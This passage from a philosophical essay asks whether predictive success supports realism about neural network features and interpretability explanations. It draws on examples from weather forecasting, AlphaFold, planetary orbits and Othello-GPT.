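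Weather forecasting also shows that a model's success depends on how it is scored. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, notes that models trained on data do well on standard measures such as root mean squared error, but that people often question how realistic their forecasts are. An unrealistic forecast can score better than a realistic one. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 10 units at either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 units at both towns the other half, so the total squared error is either 0 or 200 and averages 100. A forecaster who predicts a drop of 5 units at both towns always has a total squared error of 50. The second forecaster scores better, even though the pressure never drops by 5 units at both towns.

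A model could therefore succeed on that measure *because* it misdescribes the weather. The share of inaccurate models that succeed depends partly on how we test them, so a no miracles argument for GraphCast needs a measure that would penalise the second forecaster.

### Accurate theories and referring features

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* separates the traditional argument's two conclusions and applies them to networks. The *semantic thesis* is that the things a successful theory describes are real, so physicists who talk about electrons are referring to something. Applied to a network, it means that the network's internal representations correspond to things in the world. The *epistemic thesis* is that a successful theory is approximately true, which for a network means that the theory implicit in its computation is roughly right. Ayonrinde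 and Jaburi think that a network's ability to generalise to new data supports both theses.

The two claims need separate evidence, because a network may capture a regularity without features that match the things involved. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis implies that this is common, since it combines something close to the epistemic thesis with the claim that a network's variables don't correspond to those of its target.

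Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that networks become more likely to capture the true structure of the world as they become better predictors. They think this might explain the convergence claimed by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that larger and more accurate networks represent things in increasingly similar ways. The orbital networks that best encoded force predicted less accurately than the others, which is a counterexample to any simple version of their suggestion. Agreement between networks is also weak evidence of truth if they learned from similar data. For example, the predictions of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 agreed on the ligand's position in MEK1 even after Masters and colleagues had destroyed the binding site.

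### Do good explanations of a network succeed by luck?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to explanations that researchers propose. They assume that a trained network has an *ur-explanation*, an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Researchers can't check a proposed explanation against this account directly. But if the proposed explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions show that these activations meet Harding's criteria for representation, the explanation could be badly wrong only by a remarkable coincidence.

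This version has an important advantage over the others, because we can measure how often wrong explanations succeed. Researchers can build a network or dataset with a known structure, try out explanations on it, and count how many wrong ones pass. Some results are discouraging. For example, autoencoders reconstructed Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations from the wrong directions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also implies that passing a test doesn't support an explanation if the test allows any reversible alignment map.

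The strength of the argument therefore depends on the test. A wrong explanation can easily fit the inputs used to construct it, but it is unlikely to predict activations on new inputs with a simple map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend statistical tests of whether a proposed circuit is faithful to the network, but warn that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we should be realists about features as variables in a network's computation. This is a claim about vehicles, namely that the network really does compute with these patterns. An explanation could establish it without showing what the patterns are about. The evidence that they are about something comes from Harding's criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take as a premise.

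### Can scientists use a network as a representation?

A network's features might refer to things in the world and still be of little help to the scientists who study those things. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval asks when a model is a *scientific* representation, meaning one that lets us draw conclusions about its target by reasoning about the model. An engineer can do this with a scale model of a bridge because each beam in the model stands for a beam in the bridge. If a beam in the model bends, the engineer knows which beam in the bridge to check.

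Scientists usually give a neural network an input, read off the prediction and believe it. They don't need to know which part of the network stands for which part of the system they are studying, and usually nobody does. Kieval accepts that probes and patching can show that a network uses information about some property and that this information helps it predict. But he thinks these methods mainly explain what the network is doing. To learn about the system itself, scientists would need a way to read the network's structure as a description of that system, and an experiment on the network doesn't necessarily give them that.

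Sullivan took the opposite side in 2023. As Kieval reports her view, people who deny that networks represent their targets have too rigid an idea of representation. A toy model in physics or economics can represent a target it hardly resembles, because scientists know how to interpret the model. Sullivan thinks networks work similarly, and that choices about their design and data involve the same kind of idealisation. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also regards deep learning models as highly idealised representations of their targets. Buijsman and Durán, in *Epistemic Implications of Machine Learning Models in Science*, are closer to the sceptics and hold that machine learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities.

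Kieval replies that idealisation isn't enough for scientific representation. An economist using a toy model of a market can say which variable stands for price and reason from a change in that variable to a change in the real market. Users of a typical network can't do this with its weights. One could define scientific representation to include any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another, but Kieval fears that this would make the idea trivial. Critics have a similar worry about quasi-representations.

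Kieval allows one exception, for networks whose architecture reflects knowledge of the target. AlphaFold 2's designers made its distance estimates respect the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. He argues that such constraints give scientists some reason to think the network has learned real structure, even if they can't say what its features mean.

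AlphaFold 3 is an awkward case for this proposal. According to Masters and colleagues, its designers removed several of the special provisions for amino acids and chemical bonds, and the new version handles more kinds of molecule, so less built-in theory went together with wider success. But the model also fails on altered binding sites, which is the kind of failure we would expect from Kieval's warning about general-purpose designs. His proposal may be better as advice about how far to trust a model on unusual inputs than as an explanation of why it succeeds on ordinary ones.

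Kieval's objection to probes and patching is strongest when research stops at the network. Goodfire went further by testing fragment length on patients without using the network. The classifier's features had suggested a claim about Alzheimer's disease, but the evidence for it had to come from the patients' data. Kieval's objection also leaves open whether features refer, because he describes the network itself as the user of its internal representations. A feature could stand for something in the network's own processing even if no scientist could use it.

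### Which features could success identify?

Even a sound no miracles argument would often be unable to choose between features, because different combinations of internal values can produce the same predictions. Planetary orbits provide an exact example. The acceleration of a planet towards a much heavier star is

acceleration = G × M / r²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the star and r is the distance between them. If we double M and halve G, every predicted orbit stays the same. A network could therefore predict orbits perfectly with one internal value that is twice the star's mass and another that is half the gravitational constant. Its success is evidence that it gets the product right, but no evidence about either factor.

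Experiments on features can distinguish such cases if they test more than the predictions the model already makes. We could copy the supposed mass into a different calculation, such as one that needs the star's mass but not G, and check whether the result is correct. We can't infer the outcome from the model's success at predicting orbits.

A no miracles argument is more likely to identify a feature if it starts from successful predictions about *that feature*. For example, when researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board, the network's moves changed as predicted. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the edited activations had nothing to do with the squares. No one could have learned from the network's accuracy on ordinary games that it had an internal board, or where that board was.

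A comparable test for AlphaFold 3 would change the pair activations for two amino acids so that a probe decodes a shorter distance between them. If the activations represent that distance and the model uses them that way, the two amino acids should move closer together in the predicted structure, neighbouring ones should shift only as far as geometry requires, and the rest should stay in place.
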